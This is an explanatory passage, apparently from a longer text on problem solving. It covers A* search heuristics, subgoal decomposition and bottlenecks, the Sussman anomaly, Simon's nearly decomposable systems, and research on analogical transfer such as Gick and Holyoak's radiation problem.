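In the maze below, the solver starts in row 3, column 3, and must reach row 3, column 7, by moving up, down, left or right. Each open square shows the number of steps needed to reach it from the start plus the estimated number of steps from there to the goal. The solver always continues from the square with the lowest total. The estimate ignores walls, so it is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the square and the goal.

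| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 8 | 3 + 7 | 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 2 |
| 2 | 3 + 7 | 2 + 6 | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | Wall | 6 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 6 | 1 + 5 | **Start** 0 + 4 | 1 + 3 | Wall | 5 + 1 | **Goal** 6 + 0 |
| 4 | 3 + 7 | 2 + 6 | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 1 |
| 5 | 4 + 8 | 3 + 7 | 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 2 |

The shortest route goes under the wall and takes six steps. Breadth-first search has no estimate and explores squares in order of their distance from the start, so it has to explore all 28 squares that are less than six steps away. A\* never explores a square with a total above six, so it explores at most 11 squares before the goal. Several of these squares are tied at a total of six, and if the ties happen to be broken well, A\* explores only six squares.

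A\* still finds the shortest route, because the estimate is never too high. Suppose it had found an eight-step route first. Some square on the six-step route would still be waiting to be explored, with a total of six or less, so A\* would have to explore that square before accepting the longer route. If an estimate could be too high, that square's total might be above eight, and A\* might accept the eight-step route.

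*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar comparison on a larger grid, where breadth-first search visited 49 squares and A\* visited 28. The saving depends on how much the missing constraints matter. If a wall forms a deep pocket facing the start, the squares inside look promising because they are close to the goal, and A\* may explore most of them before going around the wall.

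Relaxing a problem further makes the estimate easier to compute but less useful for guiding the search. If the estimate is zero everywhere, it needs no computation, but A\* explores squares in order of distance from the start, as breadth-first search does. If the estimate takes every wall into account, A\* can go almost straight to the goal, but computing the estimate means solving the maze. Removing the walls works well because the estimate takes only one addition per square and still guides the search roughly toward the goal.

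The same estimate works for any start and goal in the maze, so a solver who has found a good way to relax one problem can often reuse it. But she first has to know which constraints to drop. Leon Lang raised this point in a comment on Wentworth's essay, doubting that "relax the problem" was a clear instruction. Someone planning a walk through the maze could instead ignore the goal's column and keep the walls, a valid relaxation but usually a less helpful one.

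People in Ho's experiments seem to use relaxation differently from A\*. The algorithm ignores walls only when estimating distances, and checks every step against the real maze. A person who leaves a wall off her mental map may plan her whole route as if it weren't there. Her planning problem is smaller than A\*'s, but if the wall matters, she will find out only when she reaches it.

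## How does dividing a problem into subproblems save work?

Someone who wants to cook dinner usually chooses a recipe, then plans the shopping, and only later thinks about what to do in the kitchen. Each stage ends at a subgoal, so she can plan one stage at a time. Unlike abstraction, dividing the problem lets her keep every detail, as long as she doesn't have to consider them all at once.

Dividing a problem into subproblems can remove nearly all of the candidates a solver would otherwise have to examine. But the solver has to find useful subgoals without much effort, and solving one part must not undo the solution to another.

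### The arithmetic of a halfway point

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps to solve and offers three options at each step. There are 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 paths. If the solver knows a state halfway along the solution, she can search separately for the six steps that lead to it and the six that lead from it to the goal. Each half has 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 paths, so she has at most 2 × 729 = 1,458 to check.

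Without the subgoal, each of the 729 ways to begin can combine with each of the 729 ways to continue, which gives 729 × 729 = 531,441 candidates. The subgoal lets a solver search the two parts separately, which leaves 729 + 729 = 1,458. Further subgoals help too, but the first saves by far the most work.

| Subgoals known | Steps in each part | Paths to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 531,441 |
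| 1 | 6 | 1,458 |
| 2 | 4 | 243 |
| 3 | 3 | 108 |
| 5 | 2 | 54 |
| 11 | 1 | 36 |

The position of the subgoal also matters. If it comes after three steps instead of six, the solver has 3<sup>3</sup> + 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,710 paths to check, more than 13 times as many as with a subgoal at the halfway point.

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, an ideal subgoal is to get both smaller disks onto peg B. That takes three moves, and after the large disk has moved, three more finish the puzzle. With this subgoal, the solver has at most 27 + 27 = 54 sequences of three moves to consider, compared with up to 2,187 sequences of seven moves without it.

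In the 12-step problem, however, the solver may not know which state is the halfway point. If she has to try candidates one at a time, she may have to check 1,458 paths for each wrong one. After 364 wrong candidates, she could have checked 530,712 paths, which removes almost all of the saving. There could be as many as 729 states six steps from the start, and following 729 paths from each means checking 531,441 combinations, as many as in the original search.

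A solver can still save work if she uses the same subgoal many times. Suppose she searches all 531,441 paths to find the halfway state, and then meets 99 other problems whose solutions pass through the same state halfway. She searches only 1,458 paths for each of these, so her average over all 100 problems is under 7,000.

### Choosing subgoals, ordering them and reaching them

In 2020, Correa and colleagues modeled this trade-off between the quality of a solution and the work of planning it. Their example is a man who leaves work to post a parcel. He rarely goes to the post office, but he knows a café on the way, so he plans a route to the café and then one from there.

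The model has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm finds the steps to the next subgoal. The middle level decides which subgoals to visit on a particular trip, and in what order. At the top, the model selects one set of subgoals to use for all trips around the town. The value of going from place *s* to subgoal *z* is:

R(*s*, *z*) = −D(*s*, *z*) − C(*s*, *z*)

D is the number of steps, and C is the amount of computation used to find them, measured for example by the number of places the algorithm examines. Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps and the search for it examines 40 places. The value of that route is −(10 + 40) = −50. If the route through the café takes 12 steps but its two searches examine only 20 places in total, its value is −(12 + 20) = −32, so the café is worth using even though the walk is longer.

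The model adds up the values of the stages in each trip, then averages these totals over all the trips the person might make. A central place such as a train station therefore makes a good subgoal, while a friend's house on the edge of town helps only on trips to see that friend.

On the earlier grid, the best subgoal cut the number of squares visited from 49 to 26 for breadth-first search and from 28 to 13 for A\*. This saving of about half is much smaller than in the 12-step problem because the algorithms visit squares rather than trying every path. In open space, the number of squares within *d* steps grows roughly with *d*<sup>2</sup>, so two searches of half the length cover about 2 × (*d*/2)<sup>2</sup> = *d*<sup>2</sup>/2 squares, half as many.

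A subgoal can make planning slower. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random walk, which moves to a neighbouring square at random until it reaches the goal. The walk may well get there without passing through the subgoal, so requiring it to visit the subgoal first adds work.

Ordering the subgoals can also be a large problem in itself. In the gem-collecting puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues, the gems are ready-made subgoals, but a player can collect eight gems in 8! = 40,320 orders.

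### Bottlenecks make good subgoals

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated a program learning to find its way through four connected rooms. It learned much faster when they gave it ready-made routines for reaching the doorways. But when they gave it routines for reaching the corners instead, it learned more slowly than with no routines at all.

Solway and colleagues defined the best division of an environment as the one that minimises the average number of attempts a learner needs to find solutions by trial and error. This division usually cuts the environment at bottlenecks, the few places that connect otherwise separate regions. Examples are doorways and the position in the Tower of Hanoi that lets the large disk move. In the three-disk version, the 27 states form three regions of nine, one for each position of the large disk.

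In an experiment on whether people notice bottlenecks, 40 people learned the layout of a virtual town with ten locations. They never saw a map and only memorised which locations were next to each other. Every location had three neighbours. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could travel to from anywhere in town. After adjusting for chance, they chose the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others.

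In another experiment, people were quicker to say whether a location was on the shortest route when it was a bottleneck, which suggests that they thought of the bottlenecks first. In Tower of Hanoi problems with two equally short solutions, 17 people more often chose the solution that crossed fewer boundaries between regions, and seven people more often chose the other.

The 2020 model explains all of these results except the choice of bus stops. In that town, no subgoal reduces the work of breadth-first search. Correa and colleagues suggest that choosing a bus stop may involve a different process from planning. This is plausible because a bus stop shortens the journey itself, whereas a subgoal only makes it easier to plan.

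In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020), Tomov, Yagati and colleagues propose that people group places into clusters, which can form larger clusters. Their example is someone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who craves ice cream from a shop in Lugo, Spain. She first thinks of a flight to Spain, then of a taxi to the airport, and doesn't plan her individual steps until she takes them.

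If a billion places are grouped into nine levels of clusters, a traveller planning a route has to consider about ten places in a cluster, plus one item for each of the nine levels. That makes about 19 units of work, compared with a billion without clusters. But this work finds only the first few steps, and she has to plan the rest on the way. She may also miss a shortcut between two clusters because her simplified map leaves it out.

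Tomov and colleagues also found that people's clusters depended on which trips they had practised, even when the map had no natural regions. The clusters helped people on some new trips and made them worse at others. A division that suits one set of problems can make later ones harder, as the familiar method did in Luchins's water jar experiments.

### Testing which subgoals people choose

An obvious bottleneck is a poor test of these theories because nearly all of them predict that people will choose it. Correa and colleagues (2023) therefore randomly sampled 30 maps from the 1,676 that suited their experiment, out of all 11,117 ways to connect eight places. Many of these maps had no obvious regions.

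Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, the researchers analysed the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably well. Each person learned one map by making 30 trips between places that weren't directly connected. The places appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen didn't help people find the route. During a trip, people saw only the connections from their current location, but they could look at the whole map between trips.

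For each of ten trips, participants then chose a place they would visit on the way and a place they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to.

Correa and colleagues compared these answers with several theories, including betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. In a row of five places, A to E, the middle place C is on four such routes (A to D, A to E, B to D and B to E). B and D are on three each, and the two ends are on none.

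They also tested three versions of their own model, each with a different search algorithm. One used iterative deepening, which searches one step ahead, then starts again and searches two, and so on until it reaches the goal. They compared this with the progressive deepening that de Groot saw in chess players.

The table shows how much better each theory predicted people's answers than random guessing did. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

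| Theory | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Places visited most during training | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
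| Places with the most neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |

Betweenness centrality did best on all three questions, ahead of the researchers' own model. The researchers argue that people may use it as a shortcut, because it usually picks out the same places as the iterative deepening model. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if people preferred central places for a reason unrelated to the effort of planning.

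The evidence that subgoals made planning easier is weaker. People who named more subgoals took somewhat shorter routes, but the researchers found no evidence that they finished their trips faster. Careful participants might both take short routes and name many subgoals. The study also wasn't designed to measure thinking time. Its instructions suggested setting subgoals, so it is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would use any unprompted.

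### Where do cheap subgoals come from?

Correa and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best subgoals by checking every possibility takes more computation than solving the task directly. Betweenness centrality doesn't avoid this problem, because calculating it exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and even eight places make 28 pairs.

Counting visits to each place would be much easier. The researchers tested whether people do this by adding short trips to places people had visited less often, so that the most central places were not always the most visited. The number of visits then predicted people's answers much less well than betweenness centrality did.

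Practice may still provide subgoals less directly. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to find shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the networks tended to choose the one through more central places, although training had presented the alternatives equally often. They did this even on trips they hadn't practised, and without calculating how central each place was. The preference was small, and the result shows that people could acquire subgoals this way, but not that they do.

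Researchers can study subgoals by tracking people's eye movements instead of asking them questions. In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo, 2026), 34 people studied a map for 15 seconds before steering a virtual boat to two goals. At first their eyes jumped far across the map. Later the jumps became shorter and people looked at each spot for longer. They focused most on the squares that mattered most for keeping parts of the map connected.

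We would expect this if people first chose subgoals and then worked out the details between them. But people also had to find out where the goals might be, which could explain the large jumps at the beginning. The attention to critical squares is better evidence, since those squares are natural subgoals.

### When one subgoal undoes another

A problem can have obvious parts and still be hard to divide. The best-known example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time.

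The goal has two parts, so it seems natural to achieve one and then the other. The table compares the result of each order with the shortest solution.

| Move | First put A on B | First put B on C | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | Finished |
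| 5 | A onto B | A to the table | |
| 6 | Finished | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

In the first order, the solver gets A onto B in two moves, but then has to take A off again to move B. In the second, she puts B on C immediately, but then has to take both blocks off A. Neither order is the shortest, because the shortest solution requires starting the first part, completing the second, and then finishing the first.

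The blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, but the problem is hard for someone who treats each part of the goal as a separate subproblem. Someone who instead chooses subgoals that build the tower from the bottom up puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, and never has to undo anything.

Programs can also avoid the trap by waiting to decide the order of steps. In 1975, Earl Sacerdoti described a planning program called NOAH that first made a separate plan for each part of the goal. It then looked for steps in one plan that would interfere with another, and ordered the steps to avoid the conflict. Finding and resolving these conflicts takes work, so separating the parts saves less when they interfere more.

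Sometimes solving the subproblems in any useful order requires undoing earlier work. People who solve a Rubik's Cube layer by layer have to disturb the finished layers to complete the last one. They memorise sequences of turns that put the finished layers back at the end. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Richard Korf wrote a program that found such sequences by itself and used them to solve the cube one piece at a time.

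### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes when division works. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100<sup>10</sup> combinations, so a thief who tried them at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicked when it reached the right setting, he could set one dial at a time. He would need about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total.

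The clicks help because the thief learns from them that part of his solution is right before he has the rest. The dials also have to be independent. If turning the second dial moved the first, he would lose his earlier progress, like the solver who puts A on B too early.

Real problems rarely have completely independent parts. Simon argued that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts affect each other much less than the elements within each part affect one another. He compared such a system to a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures differ at first, they even out within each room long before they even out across the building. For a short time, one can therefore predict what happens in one room without knowing much about the others.

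Someone working on a nearly decomposable problem can solve its parts separately and then make small adjustments where those parts affect each other. If the parts affect each other strongly, the adjustments may take as much work as solving the whole problem at once.

Simon thought near-decomposability was common in nature, but he recognised that people might fail to notice or understand systems that lack it. If people mostly solve problems that divide easily, they may examine few candidates as much because of the problems themselves as because of how they solve them.

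### The Wright brothers

People trying to invent the aeroplane divided the problem in different ways. In *The Airplane and the Logic of Invention* (1992), the psychologist Gary Bradshaw argued that most of the Wright brothers' rivals searched among whole-aircraft designs. They changed the number, shape or arrangement of the wings, built the result and tried to fly it.

The Wrights instead treated lift, control and propulsion largely as separate problems. In 1899, before they built anything that could carry a person, they used a kite to test a way of controlling an aircraft by twisting its wings. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 miniature wings, then measured a few dozen in detail. They turned to the engine and propellers only after their 1902 glider flew well.

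Suppose someone has 200 possible wings, ten control systems and ten propellers. These parts can be combined into 200 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 different aircraft, but testing each part separately takes only 220 tests. The Wrights built just five craft up to their first powered flight in 1903: the kite, three gliders and the powered aeroplane. But they had compared a great many wings, so counting only whole aircraft greatly understates how much they searched.

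Testing the parts separately also made failures easier to understand. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched his full-size aircraft twice in 1903, and both times it fell into the Potomac River. He blamed the launching mechanism, while others thought the structure was too weak. With the wind tunnel, the Wrights could test one part without needing the others to work, just as the clicks of Simon's defective safe let someone check one dial at a time.

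The parts of an aeroplane are not completely independent, though. When the Wrights twisted the wings to tilt the aircraft, the rising wing also met more air resistance, which could turn the aircraft the wrong way. Solving one problem had created another, but they fixed it in 1902 with a fairly small adjustment, making the tail rudder movable and linking it to the wing controls.

Bradshaw convincingly explains why the Wrights needed so few aircraft, but it is less clear how much of their success his explanation accounts for. Langley and the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had also measured the lift of separate wings, so their methods partly overlapped with the Wrights'. The Wrights could also learn from both men's work, and they emphasized control more than most of their rivals did. With only one historical case, we can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of dividing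 the problem.

### Pólya's auxiliary problems

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya recommended a more general kind of subproblem, called an auxiliary problem. People work on it because they hope it will help them solve the original problem. It may be part of the original problem, but it doesn't have to be.

One of his examples is finding the diagonal of a rectangular box, the line from one corner through the middle to the opposite corner. Suppose the base measures 3 by 4 and the height is 12. A student who knows Pythagoras's theorem for flat triangles may not see how to use it here. The auxiliary problem is to find the diagonal of the base, which is √(3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup>) = 5. That line, the height and the diagonal of the box form another right-angled triangle, so the answer is √(5<sup>2</sup> + 12<sup>2</sup>) = 13.

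The question does not mention the subgoal, which is to find the diagonal of the base. Once the student thinks of it, both steps are routine, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding it. Pólya's suggestions for finding it include looking at the unknown, introducing a new element such as an extra line, and solving only part of the problem first.

Pólya also warned that time spent on an auxiliary problem may be wasted if that problem is too hard or doesn't help with the original. Schoenfeld later argued that Pólya's suggestions were too general for most students to use. "Solve an easier related problem", for instance, covers many different strategies, and students have to learn when each is likely to work.

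## When does analogy supply a solution?

Pólya also advised people who were stuck to look for a similar problem they had already solved. Psychologists call this analogical transfer, using the structure of a solved problem (the source) to solve a new one (the target). When it works, the solver may need to consider only one candidate, because she can adapt the old solution instead of looking for a new one.

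In experiments, most people can use an analogy once someone points it out, but far fewer think of it without help. So the hard part is usually finding the right memory. People may compare a new problem with many memories without being aware of it, in which case a single analogy could be the result of a large search.

### The tumour and the fortress

Karl Duncker, who devised the candle problem described earlier, also wrote the radiation problem. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue?

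One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Each ray is harmless by itself, but together they destroy the tumour where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this solution, and both needed prompting.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether a story about a general could help people solve a problem. The general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined. The table matches the parts of the story with the parts of the problem.

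| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| A fortress stands in the middle of a country | A tumour lies inside the body |
| A general wants to capture it with his army | A doctor wants to destroy it with rays |
| Many roads lead to the fortress | Rays could enter from many directions (the problem does not mention this) |
| The whole army would set off the mines on a road | Strong rays would destroy healthy tissue |
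| A small group can pass safely but can't capture the fortress | A weak ray is harmless but can't destroy the tumour |
| The general sends small groups down different roads | The doctor sends weak rays from different directions |
| The groups arrive together and capture the fortress | The rays meet and destroy the tumour |

The story doesn't match the ray problem perfectly. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue around them. A general can split his army, but a doctor may need several ray machines. The solver also has to realise that rays can come from many directions. Several participants said they got this idea from a phrase in the story comparing the roads to the spokes of a wheel.

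### What a hint changes

Gick and Holyoak varied the story, how people studied it and whether they got a hint to use it. The percentages below include partial solutions, in which people thought of using several directions but left out another part of the answer.

| What people read first | Hint to use it | People | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | None | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story | Yes | 47 | 76% |
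| Parade story | Yes | 45 | 49% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | Yes | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story, memorised with two unrelated stories | No | 15 | 20% |

In the parade story, the general sends his soldiers down different roads so that the whole country can see them. The solution is the same as in the fortress story, but he has nothing to attack and no mines to avoid. The parade story still helped many people, so a partial analogy can be enough. The fortress story helped more, probably because people could also match the reasons for dividing the army.

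The last two rows show how much the hint matters. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference between them. The hint said only that one of the stories might help, not how it applied. Most people could therefore work out how to apply the story, but without the hint they didn't think of using it.

The hint also greatly narrowed the search for a source. Gick and Holyoak point out that people given the hint could test each of the three stories in turn. Without it, almost anything in memory might be relevant.

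The unhinted group had only 15 people, 3 of whom succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. In another experiment, 37 people memorised the fortress story without the two unrelated ones, and 43% found the solution before getting a hint, including two who found it before reading the story. The total rose to 76% after the hint, so about a third of the group could use the story but needed someone to tell them to.

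People are more likely to notice an analogy if they have compared two examples of the same idea. *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) proposes that comparison helps people form a schema, a general description of what the examples share. For the fortress and the tumour, the schema might be "if a large force would do damage on the way, send small forces from several directions". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who wrote better schemas transferred the solution more often, both before and after a hint.

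The benefit extends beyond puzzles. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) reports that beginners learning negotiation did markedly better if they compared two cases than if they studied the same two separately. A schema, like the abstractions discussed earlier, leaves out details, so a new problem can match it without involving soldiers or tumours.

### An analogy can crowd out other ideas

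People who read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.17 solutions besides the one it suggested, compared with 2.12 for people who read no story. 2% of them thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of the people without a story. So the analogy helped people find a good solution and reduced the number of candidates they considered.

This saves effort if the analogy is sound. But Gick and Holyoak also gave ten people a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them (80%) suggested opening a path to the tumour by operating or inserting a tube, although they had been told that operating was impossible. Among the 30 people who read a different story or none, 43% did so.

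People's own solutions can also mislead them. In another experiment, participants first had to work out how the general could capture the fortress. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of them went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with three of the other 21 participants. Spreading out the treatment doesn't help, because the healthy tissue receives the same treatment as the tumour. But participants had to write down every idea, so they may not have believed this one would work.

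### Which similarities count?

A fortress looks nothing like a tumour, so analogy can't depend on how many features two things share. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposed a theory of which similarities people use. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it."

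In Gentner's theory, people who interpret an analogy try to carry over the relations between objects and leave out the objects' attributes. Because only the relation "half of" matters, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 is much closer to 2 than to 200. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

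Gentner's main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system, in which the nucleus corresponds to the sun and an electron to a planet. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet. But people carry over only the difference in mass, because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system of relations that also includes distance, attraction and motion.

The forces in the two systems have equations of the same form. Gravity pulls the sun and a planet together with a force F = GMm/R<sup>2</sup>, where M and m are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. A nucleus and an electron attract each other with an electric force F = kQq/R<sup>2</sup>, where Q and q are the sizes of their charges and k is another constant. In both cases, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

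In *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (1991), Clement and Gentner tested the preference for connected systems. They showed people analogies and asked which of two shared facts mattered more. People tended to choose the fact whose cause was also shared.

People also keep their matches consistent. In 1992, Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked people to compare the Gulf War with the Second World War, with Saddam Hussein as Hitler. Participants who matched George Bush with Churchill also matched the United States of 1991 with wartime Britain, while those who matched him with Roosevelt chose the wartime United States.

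Systematicity can greatly reduce the number of matches a solver has to consider. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pair five objects in one story with five in another. But once a solver has matched the fortress with the tumour and the army with the rays, most of the other pairs follow. Gentner's theory describes which matches people prefer, but not the order in which they find them.

### What brings a source to mind?

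The radiation problem should have reminded people of the fortress if they searched memory for shared relations. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) studied which similarities bring a story to mind. Participants read a large set of stories, then read new ones about a week later. Some of the new stories had similar characters and objects to an earlier story, while others had a similar plot but different characters. Participants wrote down any earlier story they were reminded of, then judged how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other.

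Similarity of characters and objects best predicted which stories came to mind. But people judged the soundness of a match mainly by its relations, and many of the matches that had come to mind most easily seemed unsound to them. In a further experiment, people could use relations to tell possible matches apart, so they had stored the plots in memory.

Mark Keane found a similar difference with the radiation problem. People remembered a story about a surgeon much more often than the one about the general, but could apply either equally well once they had it in mind. But Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh found in 1987 that relations and surface features influenced retrieval about equally, while only relations affected whether people could apply the source.

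### A cheap comparison, then a costly one

Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) built MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), a computer model meant to explain why people judge matches by shared relations but retrieve them mostly by surface features. The model first compares the new problem quickly and roughly with every item in a large pool of memories, then carefully with the few that scored best.

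For the rough comparison, the model represents each memory as a list of how much of each kind of content it contains. The model then multiplies the matching entries in two lists and adds the products. The invented example below compares the radiation problem with the fortress story and a story about two doctors arguing over the fee for removing a tumour.

| Content | Radiation problem | Doctors' argument | Fortress story |
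|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tumour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| General | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fortress | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Destroy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prevent | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The argument between the doctors scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, and the fortress story scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If memory contains many stories about doctors, the fortress story may never reach the careful comparison. The rough comparison also ignores how the parts fit together, so it can't distinguish a general who destroys a fortress from a fortress whose guns destroy a general.

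The careful comparison uses Gentner's rules to match the relations. It rules out the doctors' argument as a guide to treating the tumour, but it applies only to stories that have passed the rough comparison, so someone can be a good judge of analogies and still miss the best one. A purely relational match can occasionally pass the rough comparison, for instance when nothing in memory has a stronger surface resemblance.

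Suppose the pool contains 100,000 memories, five of them reach the careful comparison, and the solver mentions only the best. A researcher would count one candidate in a think-aloud protocol, five careful comparisons, or 100,005 comparisons in total. By the last count, this is a very large search in the narrow sense.

But we don't know whether people do anything like this. Forbus and colleagues leave open whether the pool is the whole of long-term memory or a smaller set that some other process has already selected. Their evidence is which stories people remember, and that doesn't show how many comparisons the brain makes. A network in which similar memories activate each other could bring the same stories to mind without scoring each memory separately.

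Some models avoid the search by filing memories under abstract themes, so that a problem about dividing a force would lead straight to other problems of that kind. The evidence counts against this approach. Forbus and colleagues argue that such a system would usually find the best relational match, whereas people often don't.

### Experts are misled too, but recover faster

Experts might avoid superficial matches, since physicists sort problems by their underlying principles. In 1988, Laura Novick gave people with more and less expertise in mathematics a set of problems to study, then a new problem to solve. One of the studied problems required the same method as the new one but had a different story, while another had a similar story but required a different method.

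Experts and novices both often thought first of the problem with the similar story, but experts rejected it sooner. Experts were also more likely to transfer a method without a hint when the problems shared only their structure. Mathematical knowledge therefore seems to help people evaluate what comes to mind at least as much as it helps them retrieve it. An expert may thus examine more earlier problems than a novice who accepts the first one.

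After choosing a better source, a solver still has to adapt its method to the new problem. Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish this step from retrieving the source and mapping it onto the target. In an example based on problems from their research, a student knows how to find the smallest number of plants that leaves two over when planted in rows of 10, 4 or 5, but none in rows of 6. The smallest number divisible by 10, 4 and 5 is 20, so she adds 2 to multiples of 20. This gives 22 and then 42, the first result divisible by 6.

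She then has to find the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. One person is left over when the band marches in rows of 12, 8 or 3, but nobody is left over in rows of 5. She can match the rows of plants with the rows of musicians, but she still has to replace 20 with 24 and add 1 instead of 2. This leaves seven possible sizes (49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 and 193), of which only 145 is divisible by 5.

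The analogy reduces more than 150 possible answers to seven, which the student still has to check. It is a good way to generate candidates, but it doesn't supply the answer.

Adaptation can also go wrong. Dinsmore et al. (2014) found many cases of negative transfer, in which learning from an earlier problem interferes with solving a new one. Prior knowledge predicted success only when the problems differed in structure, possibly because people need more knowledge to notice when an old method no longer fits.

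### Why do scientists use so many analogies?

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at four leading molecular biology laboratories. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, or about six per meeting. This seems hard to reconcile with the students who couldn't connect a problem about a tumour with a story they had just memorised.

However, only two of the 99 analogies came from outside biology. The others compared one organism, gene or experiment with another, so the source and target usually shared surface features as well as relations. A biologist who thinks of a similar gene in another virus may well be using the kind of retrieval that misled Novick's participants. It works better for her because genes that look alike often behave alike.

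Dunbar also described two laboratories where proteins were sticking to a filter. Members of one laboratory came from different fields and found a solution within minutes at a meeting, partly by using analogies. The other laboratory consisted of specialists in the bacterium *E. coli*, who spent weeks testing possible fixes. A group can search several people's memories at once, which may explain the difference. But Dunbar compared only two laboratories, and they may have differed in other ways.

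Scientists often forgot these analogies afterwards. Dunbar compared them to scaffolding that builders take down when they finish. Interviews about a discovery could therefore miss many of the analogies the scientist considered.

Dunbar and Isabelle Blanchette suggested that people also did poorly in the laboratory because experimenters had chosen the sources. In 2000, they asked people to think of their own analogies for a government's budget deficit. Most of the analogies came from outside politics and economics, so people seemed to depend much less on surface features.

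That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because people know far more stories about other subjects than about budgets. Suppose someone knows 50 suitable stories about economics and 5,000 about other subjects, and each economic story is 20 times as likely to come to mind. The economic stories have a total weight of 50 × 20 = 1,000, compared with 5,000 for the others. About 83% of that person's analogies will therefore come from outside economics, even though surface similarity strongly affects which stories come to mind.

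People may also invent an analogy instead of remembering one. In 2015, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino ran a retrieval test that allowed for both problems. They asked people to find analogies for situations that matched well-known films. People were more likely to think of the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface. So surface resemblance seems to matter even when people choose their own sources, although Dunbar was right that people use analogies far more often than the early experiments suggested.

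Experience may also change the kind of analogy people use. In *Spontaneous Analogising in Engineering Design*, Ball, Ormerod and Morley asked expert and novice engineers to think aloud while designing an automated car rental facility. The experts used more analogies and relied mostly on general knowledge from past projects, whereas the novices more often referred to one particular case. Drawing an analogy from general knowledge is close to recognizing a familiar pattern, and an engineer who does so may not mention any source while thinking aloud.

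### A solution or only a hypothesis?

An analogy can supply a complete solution. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the hint, 57% of the people who read the fortress story gave the full answer to the radiation problem, and another 19% gave part of it. But Gick and Holyoak had written the story to fit the problem, so these figures don't measure how often people solve problems by analogy in ordinary life.

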